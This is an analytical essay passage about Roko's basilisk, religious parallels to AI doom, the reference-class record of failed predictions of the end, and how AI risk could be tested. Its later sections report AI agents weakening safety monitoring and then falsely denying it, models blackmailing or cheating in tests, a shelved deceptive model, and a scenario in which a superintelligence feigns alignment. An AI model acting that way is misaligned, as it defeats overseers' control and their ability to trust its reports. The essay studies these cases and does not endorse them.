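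1. People will one day build a superintelligence with this goal.
2. It will want to have existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
3. People who live before it can predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish those who gave too little, they have a reason to give more, and the AI arrives sooner.
4. A threat influences only people who know about it, so the AI would punish only them.
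5. If those people have died, the AI could simulate copies of them and torture the copies. They should fear this as much as their own torture.

The third premise is the oddest, because the AI can't cause anything that happened before it existed. Alignment Forum explains it with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob but has read the program he will run on, so she knows he will do things she dislikes unless she leaves him a large sum of money. This gives her a reason to pay before he exists.

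This is like Newcomb's problem with the human as the predictor and the AI as the one who chooses. Bob loses something by punishing Alice, just as a player loses $1,000 by taking only one box, but he gets the money because he is the kind of agent who would punish her. If Bob were a causal decision theorist, he wouldn't punish her, since by then she has already paid or not. He might if he used timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory.

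Roko's AI threatened people who were already helping to reduce existential risk. Roko wrote that it might punish anyone who knew about the risk but gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income to reducing it. People who ignored the problem would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty", while the less generous half of the donors might find it a "living hell". He admitted that this would be unjust.

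He also suggested buying a lottery ticket as a way out. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. A donor who firmly resolved to give away any winnings would therefore win in some branch, and Roko thought this would satisfy the AI.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. Many retellings reverse this and present the basilisk as a reason to donate. In the comments on his post, another user said that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to Yudkowsky's institute, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

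### The ban on LessWrong

Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. He called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only doing so could give such an AI a motive to carry out the threat. He also wanted to spare people nightmares. Roko, an intern at the institute, said one person there had already had some. Yudkowsky then banned the subject, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

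Outsiders took the ban as a sign that people on LessWrong believed the argument. The moderators had also removed the refutations, so for several years RationalWiki was the main source of information about the basilisk. The person who started the RationalWiki article recalls, in the LessWrong thread *Out of curiosity, what is the fraction of LW posters*, getting emails from readers who were obsessing about the basilisk "even though they knew intellectually it was a silly idea". Writing an article was quicker than answering each of them. After the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in 2014, LessWrong members joked in *Todays xkcd* about selling plush basilisks to raise money. Several criticised Yudkowsky for not foreseeing that censorship would make the idea famous.

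Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had acted "very foolishly", but that he had never thought Roko was right. He had feared that somebody might repair the argument, and he saw no reason to leave it up because he thought nobody could benefit from reading it. He was also shocked that Roko, who thought the idea could hurt its readers, had posted it publicly.

Yudkowsky's 2010 comment partly supports this account. In it, he already said that people should ignore such blackmail, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he also said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more of a motive to do "extremely evil things", so he did take some version of the threat seriously.

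### Why the threat fails

LessWrong's users mostly rejected the argument at the time. They objected that once the AI exists, it would gain nothing by torturing people for what they did earlier and would waste resources doing it.

A defender of the basilisk can reply that this is the argument for taking both boxes, and that some AIs might reason like people who take one. Yudkowsky answers that such an AI would do even better if people believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. Alice can rule out this bluff because she has read Bob's program, but nobody has read the program of a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky says that no one, including him, knows enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they wanted to be.

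There is also an answer to an AI that always keeps its threats. Threatening you is worth its while only if

(increase in the chance that you help) × (value of your help) > cost of punishing you.

If you would ignore the threat, the increase is zero, so the left side is zero however valuable your help might be. An AI that could simulate you accurately would discover this and leave you alone. If it couldn't simulate you accurately, it couldn't make a proper copy of you to torture either.

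Yudkowsky has defended a similar policy for ordinary bargaining. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $10 or else get nothing. You consider $5 each fair, but the other person threatens to refuse anything less than $6. If you agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, the other person can expect slightly less than

5/6 × $6 = $5,

so making the threat doesn't pay. Nobody has proved that ideally rational agents would always resist blackmail, and a human being may resolve to ignore a threat and then give in. But most dangers don't go away when people decide to ignore them, and this one largely would.

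The many-gods objection to Pascal also applies to Roko's basilisk. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that an AI with the opposite demands was just as reasonable to imagine. RationalWiki mentions the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which hates its own existence and torments the last humans for it. An AI like that would punish the people who had helped to build it. Roko accepted in 2020 that his argument has this flaw.

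One could answer that some people are trying to build an AI with good aims, and nobody is trying to build one that hates existing. But good aims make torture less likely. Yudkowsky says that if he expected a design to torture people, he would build a different AI.

Some people deny that a simulation of you would be you. If it is a separate person who resembles you, its pain gives you no selfish reason to donate, though you might pity it as you would a stranger. RationalWiki adds that an accurate copy of someone long dead would require information that no longer exists. These are good objections for people who die before the AI is built, but they don't help anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years, because the AI could punish them directly instead of punishing a copy.

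### Who believed it

A 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong asked whether Roko's argument was correct. Of the 1,469 who answered, 5 per cent said yes and 72 per cent said no. The other 23 per cent thought the argument was correct but, for other reasons, didn't think its conclusions applied. Even the 5 per cent is probably too high, since eight of the 75 people who said yes had just said they didn't know what the argument was.

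Fear was more common than belief. RationalWiki reports that about a fifth of the respondents had felt anxious about the basilisk, though more than half of these said it was only because they worry about everything. Most stopped worrying quickly; of 1,518 people, 93 had worried for a day or longer, and four for years. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures are only a rough guide.

A reader in the thread about distressed emails compared the experience to reading the description of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The reader had always considered the probability of hell "ludicrously tiny", but felt that it had gone up after reading the novel. A frightening description can feel like evidence even though it isn't, which may explain how people could fear the basilisk and also think it silly.

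Some critics suspected that Yudkowsky's institute profited from the fear, as the medieval Church profited from selling indulgences. In the survey, people who accepted the argument were about twice as likely as others to donate to the institute. But they gave a total of $6,601, roughly 5 per cent of all donations, which was in proportion to their numbers. Among people who had worried about Roko's AI, the most common donation was $10, although the AI demands everything a person can spare.

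### Edwards's hell

The essayist Ed Simon calls those who fear the basilisk "Digital Calvinists". In Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence*, he compares the basilisk with a sermon that Jonathan Edwards preached in Enfield, Connecticut, on 8 July 1741. Edwards told the congregation that God abhorred them and might cast the wicked into hell at any moment, and they screamed and sobbed. Simon sees the same fear on LessWrong, along with the same certainty about how the universe works and uncertainty about one's own place in it. He also notes that God and the basilisk are both supposed to be good, and to seem cruel only because people can't see the whole picture.

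The last of these parallels is the best. The survey suggests that Simon exaggerates the fear. "Calvinist" is also the wrong word for the basilisk, because a donor could satisfy Roko's AI by giving everything, which is much closer to the salvation by good works that Calvin rejected.

Edwards's God is also angry at sin, and the damned deserve their punishment. Roko's AI needn't be angry with anyone, because it uses torture as an incentive. The novelist Charles Stross objects that if an AI develops through many generations of self-improvement, people alive now have only a remote connection to it, so punishing them for its late arrival would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother. This is a good reason to think the punishment would be unjust, but Roko never claimed it was just.

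The exemption for people who have never heard of the AI also has no place in the teaching of Calvin, who condemned even infants. Other Christian teachings are closer to it. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus says that a servant who knew his master's wishes and ignored them will get many blows, while one who didn't know will get few. Catholics teach that people who don't know the gospel through no fault of their own can still be saved, which raises the question of why missionaries should tell them about it. In a story told by the writer Annie Dillard, a hunter asks a priest why he told him about God and sin, after the priest says he wouldn't have gone to hell if he had never heard of them.

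A missionary can answer that the gospel offers much more than an escape from hell, but believers in the basilisk have no such answer, so they should keep quiet about it. Sci Phi Journal's *Roko's Wager* (2022) calls this silence "a kind of reverse-evangelism".

Writers have also compared the basilisk with Pascal's Wager. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, the journalist Sally Adee asks whether it is just the wager for "the Soylent set", a reference to a meal-replacement drink that was popular with programmers. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* says that both bets assume "a vengeful Almighty". This is truer of the basilisk, since Pascal relied on the promise of heaven, while Roko's AI offers its donors little beyond escape from punishment.

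Pascal thought refusing to bet was as bad as betting against God, but refusing is the best available response to the basilisk because it removes the AI's reason to threaten you.

### Singler's study

Beth Singler, the scholar of digital religion who compared the Singularity with the Rapture, studied the episode in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). Her sources include Roko's post, Yudkowsky's replies, press coverage and Reddit threads in which people tried to refute the argument. On LessWrong, she mainly read the discussions without joining in.

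Singler uses the idea of implicit religion, meaning beliefs and behaviour that work like religion in a setting people regard as secular. She finds that the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, and that people expected the Singularity to be a being with its own intentions. She counts this expectation as implicit religion, which interests her because the forum's members contrasted religion with the rationality they were trying to perfect, and mocked "Goddists".

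Some evidence suggests that the idea descends from religion as well as resembling it. In the 2016 survey, 84 per cent of respondents had no religious beliefs, but only 30 per cent came from families without any, so most respondents had probably learned about hell at home. Some members said at the time that they had heard the same argument in Sunday school. Singler told the magazine Farsight that when people in Europe and North America imagine AI as a god, they draw mainly on Protestant ideas.

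However, Roko derived his conclusion from explicit premises about decision theory, and someone who had never heard of hell could have done the same. The reasoning may have come from decision theory and the imagery that made the conclusion so frightening from Christianity. Singler's study is better evidence about how people reacted to the basilisk than about how many believed in it, and it isn't meant to settle whether the argument works.

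### Death without a judge

In the standard argument for AI risk, a misaligned superintelligence would kill people because they were in the way of something else it was doing, much as a builder who drains a pond kills the frogs. Unlike Roko's basilisk, it would not be judging or punishing them.

| | Who suffers | Why | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards's hell | Sinners whom God has not saved | They deserve it | Endless torment |
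| Annihilationism | The damned | God has judged them | They cease to exist |
| Roko's basilisk | People who knew and gave too little | To make people give more | Torture, of them or their copies |
| Extinction by AI | Everyone | A side effect of some other goal | Death |

The religious doctrine closest to extinction by AI is annihilationism, the view that the damned cease to exist. Annihilationists cite Matthew's Gospel, where Jesus says that God can "destroy both soul and body in hell". Seventh-day Adventists teach this view, and the Anglican theologian John Stott cautiously defended it in 1988. One argument for it is that endless torment is out of proportion to the wrong anyone can do in a single lifetime.

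For someone who doesn't believe in an afterlife, being killed by an AI and being annihilated by God have the same result. But annihilation follows a verdict and happens only to the damned, whereas extinction by AI would kill everyone without any verdict. People who worry about s-risks, futures with suffering on an astronomical scale, fear something worse than death, but they don't usually think of it as punishment either, since most of the victims would have done nothing to bring it on themselves.

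The basilisk also assumes that alignment succeeds, at least in the sense that the AI pursues the goal its makers chose, whereas the argument for extinction assumes that alignment fails. A person with a very high p(doom) should therefore think the basilisk less likely than an optimist does, and refuting the basilisk does not refute any of the four steps of the argument for AI risk.

### The Zizians

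The Zizians, the radical group from the edges of the Bay Area's AI scene, are the usual example of AI beliefs leading to violence. AP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. It links them to six deaths since 2022:

- one of their own members, during an attack on a landlord in California
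- the landlord, whom someone killed later
- the parents of a member, Michelle Zajko, in Pennsylvania
- another member and a US Border Patrol agent, in a shootout in Vermont.

Prosecutors have charged one member with murdering the agent, and she has pleaded not guilty. They have charged another with killing the landlord. The authorities describe Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, as the group's apparent leader. Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota will defend herself in a federal gun case.

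AP's report says that beliefs about AI helped bring the group together. It doesn't mention the basilisk, claim that fear of a future AI led anyone to kill, or say which of the group's beliefs, if any, explains the violence.

Even if some of the Zizians believed in the basilisk, that wouldn't show it was false. They also held strong views about eating animals, and the deaths don't make the case for veganism any better or worse. To blame an idea for violence, we would need to know whether people who accept it become violent more often than similar people who don't. Thousands of people accept the argument for AI risk, and the Zizians are a very small group.

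Harm does count against an argument when its conclusion is that someone should do harm. If a set of plausible premises implies that you should torture or kill someone, one of the premises is probably wrong. Roko reasoned similarly when he decided that a goal that might lead to torture must be the wrong one to give an AI. The standard argument for AI risk does not have this kind of conclusion, since someone can accept all four steps and respond by campaigning for a treaty.

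## Failed predictions of the end and whether AI risk can be tested

People have wrongly predicted the end of the world for at least two thousand years. In *The AI messiah* (2022), Ryan Briggs applied this record to AI. He imagined a man who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years but perhaps in 20. If people prepare properly, they will have heaven on earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy; otherwise, everyone will die. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment have the same form. Every earlier claim of this form was wrong, so he gives new ones almost no weight, and surveys of experts who already believe the claim hardly change his mind.

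Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) cites Wikipedia's list of dates predicted for apocalyptic events, which has more than 200 entries, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. To Thelot, the warnings about AI are so similar to these prophecies that they matter more as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" than for policy.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate essay, allows for exceptions, but argues that anyone who predicts the end should show how the prediction differs from earlier ones and why the difference makes it more credible. Climate scientists pass this test. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming, and ten got the amount about right. The student thinks AI researchers fail it because their field has so often promised too much. Japan's Fifth Generation Project, for example, spent $850 million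 on AI between 1981 and 1992 and achieved little. But those promises were about how quickly AI would improve, and in the past few years most forecasters have underestimated that.

### From 200 failures to a probability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple way to turn a record like this into a number. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen next time as

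(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule starts by treating every possible success rate, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. It then averages those rates, giving more weight to the ones that fit the record better. After 200 failed predictions and no successes, the next one has a 1/202 chance of being right, or about 0.5 per cent.

That is low, but not close enough to zero for Briggs's argument to work, because it is five times the one-in-a-thousand risk that would already justify a large government programme.

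The rule also makes two doubtful assumptions, which push the answer in opposite directions. First, it gives a probability of one half when there is no record, so the first person to announce a date for the Last Judgment would have deserved even odds. A sensible person would have started much lower and would now be well below 0.5 per cent. Second, it treats the 200 predictions as independent trials, although many of them repeat one another. A preacher who gets the date wrong, recalculates and gets it wrong again has tested one idea twice. If the list contained only 20 independent ideas, the rule would give 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

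### Choosing the reference class

A bigger problem is deciding which past cases to count. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. Briggs's class contains claims that a godlike being will soon arrive and bring either paradise or destruction. One of his readers replied with three warnings that would have sounded just as strange. In 1942 a physicist might have said that atomic weapons were coming and could end humanity. In January 2020 a doctor might have asked for a whole province to lock down because of a few cases of a new disease. In 1519 a scout might have told the Aztec emperor about strangers arriving in giant boats. The reader chose these cases with hindsight, so they can't show how often such warnings are right. They do show that a class defined by sudden change, rather than by the arrival of a godlike being, can include warnings that came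 true as well as ones that didn't.

Rough counts for four possible classes give very different answers.

| Reference class | Record | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Religious predictions of the end | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5% |
| Technological dangers that many people expected to end civilisation | 0 of 5 did | 14% |
| Technologies whose own makers raised the alarm | 0 of 2 ended civilisation | 25% |
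| Other human species after ours spread | 4 of 4 died out | 83% |

The five technological dangers come from Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a history published in April 2026. They are modern warfare, nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming. According to Palladium, no popular fear of this kind existed during the Industrial Revolution. Victorian intellectuals worried that British industry would fail when the country's coal ran out, but the public took little notice. Then the First World War convinced nearly every commentator in the West that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. This timing counts against Thelot's theory of ancient anxieties. If the fear of technology were an old religious fear in disguise, we would expect it to have appeared during the Industrial Revolution, but it became popular only after machine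 guns had killed millions of soldiers.

Some of these predictions failed outright. Reason (2023) reports that the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s, and that the head of the Smithsonian Institution expected three-quarters of all animal species to be extinct by 2000. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares AI alarm with Ehrlich's. But the people who feared modern weapons after 1918 were right that the weapons would become much deadlier, and some foresaw the bombing of cities. Nuclear war is still possible and global warming is under way, so it is too early to count either as a false alarm.

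A warning can also look like a failure because people listened to it. *Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to the "doomsday prophet" argument, includes Will Petillo's tally of doomsday warnings that many relevant experts supported. He counts the ozone hole as a real danger that international cooperation averted, nuclear war as one that cooperation has averted so far, and mass starvation from overpopulation as a false alarm. Petillo admits that he worked from memory and that his judgments are subjective. Anyone whose prediction fails can also claim that the danger was averted, as when a prophet says that prayer postponed the end. The claim is credible for the ozone layer because scientists had measured the damage and understood the chemistry before governments acted.

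The class of makers' warnings contains only two cases. Physicists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned to control it, and in 1974 biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments, though gene splicing turned out to be safer than they had feared. With so few cases, the 25 per cent mostly reflects the rule's starting point of one half. The class is still useful because people who build a technology know more about it than outsiders and usually have reasons to play down its dangers.

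The last class gives the most alarming figure. When modern humans spread out of Africa, at least four other human species were alive, including the Neanderthals, and all are now gone. Scientists still disagree about how much modern humans caused this, and the Neanderthals didn't vanish completely, since many living people carry some of their DNA. The figure also applies only if a more capable rival has already arrived, which is the first step of the argument for AI risk and needs its own probability. If we widen the class to all mammals that have lived alongside humans, most are still here, though often in much smaller numbers.

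Nobody has a rule for picking the right class, and people tend to pick the one that supports what they already think. A more useful approach is to treat the class as a starting point and ask how far the specific evidence should move us from it. If some piece of evidence is ten times as likely to turn up when the danger is real as when it isn't, it multiplies the odds by ten. Starting from Laplace's 1 in 202, the odds are 1 to 201, and they become

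10 to 201, or about 4.7 per cent.

The evidence for most religious predictions of the end barely changes the odds that they are true, because a preacher would have found the same verses, wars and earthquakes whether or not the end was near. The history of failed prophecies is therefore a good reason to demand evidence about AI that we would be unlikely to see if AI were safe, but we can't learn from that history whether such evidence exists.

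### Nobody observes their own extinction

*Memetic Judo #1* also points out that a prediction of human extinction can come true only once, and that nobody would be left to record it as a success. Because of this selection effect, anyone who looks back over history will find that humanity survived, however dangerous that history was.

Suppose that one theory puts the risk of extinction since 1945 at 1 per cent a year, and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving for 80 years is

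0.99⁸⁰ = 45 per cent

on the first theory and

0.999⁸⁰ = 92 per cent

on the second. Our survival therefore seems to favour the safer theory by about two to one. But everyone who is around to check will find that humanity survived, whichever theory is true. If we should take that into account, survival doesn't favour either theory.

Philosophers disagree about whether we should discount humanity's survival as evidence of low risk, given that we could never have observed our own extinction. In an example from John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at you from close range and you survive. You could never have observed your own death, but it would still be reasonable to suspect that they missed on purpose. If humanity's survival is similar, it is ordinary evidence that the risk was low. Either way, this selection effect can only weaken an argument for safety, and is not a reason to think that the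 danger is high.

The selection effect also doesn't weaken the evidence from most of the failed predictions on the Wikipedia list. A religious apocalypse normally spares the faithful, so plenty of people would have noticed if any of those predictions had come true. The effect applies only to predictions that everyone will die, which are mostly modern.

Even for extinction, smaller disasters can provide evidence, because they leave survivors to record them. The Second World War, for example, killed roughly 3 per cent of humanity. If a technology were likely to kill everyone, we might expect it to cause many lesser catastrophes first, just as a region with very large earthquakes has many more small ones. No single industrial accident has killed even a thousandth of the world's population. This is evidence about technology in general, and the selection effect barely weakens it.

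The lack of smaller AI disasters is more reassuring if the danger would build up gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a sharp line between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one that could, so engineers have to get alignment right on the first attempt. If they are right, no smaller disaster need happen before the fatal one, so the lack of them is weak evidence of safety. If the danger grows gradually, we should see AI systems cause serious and then very serious harm before any of them could end humanity, and a long period without such harm would be a good reason to worry less.

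### The charge that the theory can't be tested

The founders of Mechanize, who think full automation is unavoidable, object that the argument for AI doom can't be tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book's method closer to theology than to science. They say the book develops untestable theories about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, supports them with long chains of abstract reasoning, and explains its concepts through parables. They say it then offers a choice between alignment and extinction, with no room for muddling through.

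Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, and they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares make none. They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, which would be unreasonable. They say Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's bad behavior as evidence of alien drives, but hold that a chatbot that behaves well may only be playing a friendly role. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without some sign of murderous intent.

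Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behaviour in an online appendix, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues answer that these faults are human ones, and that a model that picks up human vices from human writing is behaving as its training would lead us to expect, which is the opposite of what the book claims.

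Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which "trained" humans to have children but produced a species that invented contraception. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think this is more like bringing up a child, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. They expect AI to become safe the way cars and planes did, as engineers release a version, find its faults and fix them.

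Some readers of the review thought it demanded the wrong kind of evidence. One argued that we shouldn't expect certain dangers to appear until systems are very capable. If a person can work out how an AI might fake good behaviour during training, a future AI could presumably work it out too, even if no existing one can. That is a fair reason to take the possibility seriously, but it can't show that it is likely. Another reader said it hardly matters whether an AI's drives are alien or human, because a single human with superhuman powers and ordinary selfishness would also be extremely dangerous. This seems right, and it makes the dispute about alien drives less important than both sides suppose.

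The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to the other side. The claim that engineers will be able to fix each problem as it appears, all the way to superintelligence, is as hard to test in advance as the claim that they won't, and we would find out it was false only when somebody failed to fix a fatal problem. Mechanize's own theory that people can't refuse a sufficiently useful technology has the same problem, as Luke Drago complained. Forecasts about things that don't exist yet are often untestable as a whole, so it makes more sense to ask which parts of them we can test now.

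### Testing the first step

The arrival of superintelligence is the easiest part to check, because forecasters can predict how capable AI will be on a given date. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that the best models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

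In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped to write the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined and set out his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). One objection was that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to geniuses to machines. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment.

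Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. The 2022 argument was partly about models that couldn't correctly answer how many trophies were on a table after somebody added one to the two already there. The next generation of models could, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander also cites research in which a single general factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores. He compares Pinker's objection to a joke paper arguing that machines can never be bigger than humans because "bigger" could mean taller, wider or heavier, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

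Alexander has the stronger argument here, at least about capabilities. If failed predictions discredit the people who make them, then sceptics who expected AI to stall have lost some credibility too. But being right about capabilities is only weak evidence of being right about danger, because someone could forecast every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether a superintelligence would try to harm anyone.

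There is also some evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Forecasters often measure progress by the length of the tasks an AI can complete reliably, counted in the time a human would need. Naam found that on OpenAI's internal work this length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, and that the gap was widening. Real research is messier than a test with a clear right answer. He had almost no data from Anthropic, which publishes less.

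### Testing the second step

Companies and outside researchers can also look for misalignment in existing systems. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. A few days later, ABC News reported two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also OpenAI's. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until Hugging Face told it.

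These incidents weaken one claim in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), which is that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. That is still true, but people have now caught AIs escaping their confines, coordinating with one another and misleading their overseers, as worried researchers had said capable agents might.

They are much weaker evidence about extinction. An agent that gets round a security control to finish its task has shown that it will ignore a limit, but not that it wants power for its own sake or would hurt people to get it. The cases also don't establish how often agents misbehave. Nineteen incidents among billions of tasks could mean that misbehaviour is extremely rare, or that the company finds only a small part of it. And none of these agents caused a catastrophe, so the cases provide little evidence about the third step, which is whether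 a misaligned system could overpower humanity.

A better test would compare models over time. If Barnett and colleagues are right, bad behaviour should become rarer as companies find and fix faults, even while models grow more capable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, fixes that work on weak models should increasingly fail on strong ones. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

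Both sides can cite this case. A newer model that behaves worse is a problem for anyone who expects steady improvement. But the company caught the fault before release and brought out a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which is how the gradual approach is supposed to work. The result would be clearer if both sides had predicted in advance how often new models would fail such tests, and if someone other than the developer chose which results to publish.

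### When 2027 comes

Alexander and his co-authors did name a year in *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence pretends to be aligned, cures most diseases, and in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) pointed out on 23 November that 2027 was about six weeks away. He noted that the authors had called it their "modal", or single most likely, year and that their medians were somewhat later.

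Alexander explains in *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement of the scenario, that 2027 is when AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically. The deaths come three years later, and only in one ending, though readers can easily mistake the scenario for a prediction that the world will end in 2027. Even the most likely single year can have a low probability. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25 per cent chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge work. He gives 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045, and leaves some room for being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

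Many people's idea of what happens when a predicted date passes comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman from a Chicago suburb who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a flying saucer that would rescue the believers. According to the book, when neither came, the group decided that its faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began eagerly looking for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In his view, people who had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy found it easier to recruit others than to admit their mistake.

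Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) contradicts this story. It uses newly opened papers to show that the group had been seeking converts well before the date and that most members soon gave up their beliefs. The researchers had also interfered with the group. Some of their observers invented psychic experiences to join, and Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority at the critical moment. Kelly argues that the researchers knew their central claims were false.

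Believers do sometimes explain a failure away. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When that didn't happen, many of them left. Others decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventists grew out of that group. Since believers have reacted in both ways, nobody can assume that AI forecasters would respond as Festinger described.

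We can look at what they have done so far. The milestones below differ slightly, but all concern AI taking over the work of building AI.

| Date | The AI Futures Project's forecasts |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely single year, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says "around 2030" |
| April 2026 | His median for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
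| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace human AI researchers is likely in 2027 |

The forecasters first moved their dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then complained of substantial errors in the news coverage and corrected it in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In February the group published grades for the scenario's 2025 predictions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that by spring they were moving the dates earlier again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that their main method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on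 how much AI speeds up their programmers.

The biggest change came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put real progress five months ahead of their scenario. Others had also expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions one well-known researcher who had expected at most 1.3 times this year. It also notes that Anthropic had some of METR's key findings redacted.

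People who set dates for the Last Judgment usually choose a later date after the old one has passed. The AI forecasters instead changed theirs before the deadline, in both directions, and said which measurements had led them to do so. Their forecasts could still be wrong, and a sceptic could fairly say that someone who revises a date every few months will never be caught with a wrong one. Scoring each version by the probability it gave at the time, as weather forecasters do, would solve this problem.

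To outsiders, the revisions can still look like a prophet's excuses. Wennerberg (2026) wrote *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* the day after the November update, and opens by saying that the prophets of doom "have updated their timelines". He accepts that they are sincere but thinks they communicate badly. As an example, he cites the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who put a striking forecast in the middle of a long and heavily qualified post. Shlegeris thinks there is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that within a year, misaligned AI will stop ordinary people from going about their lives normally, because they are dead or because of wars and other damage. People still alive at the end of that year could check whether this had happened.

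Mowshowitz expects that if 2027 passes quietly, critics will say everyone who worried about that year has been discredited. In *AI #194* he says that the forecasters should then lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump about a 29 per cent chance of winning, while others had given Clinton a 99 per cent chance.

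We can work out how much that is. If Clinton had won, the result would have favoured the people who said 99 per cent over Silver, who said 71, by

0.99 / 0.71 = 1.4 to one,

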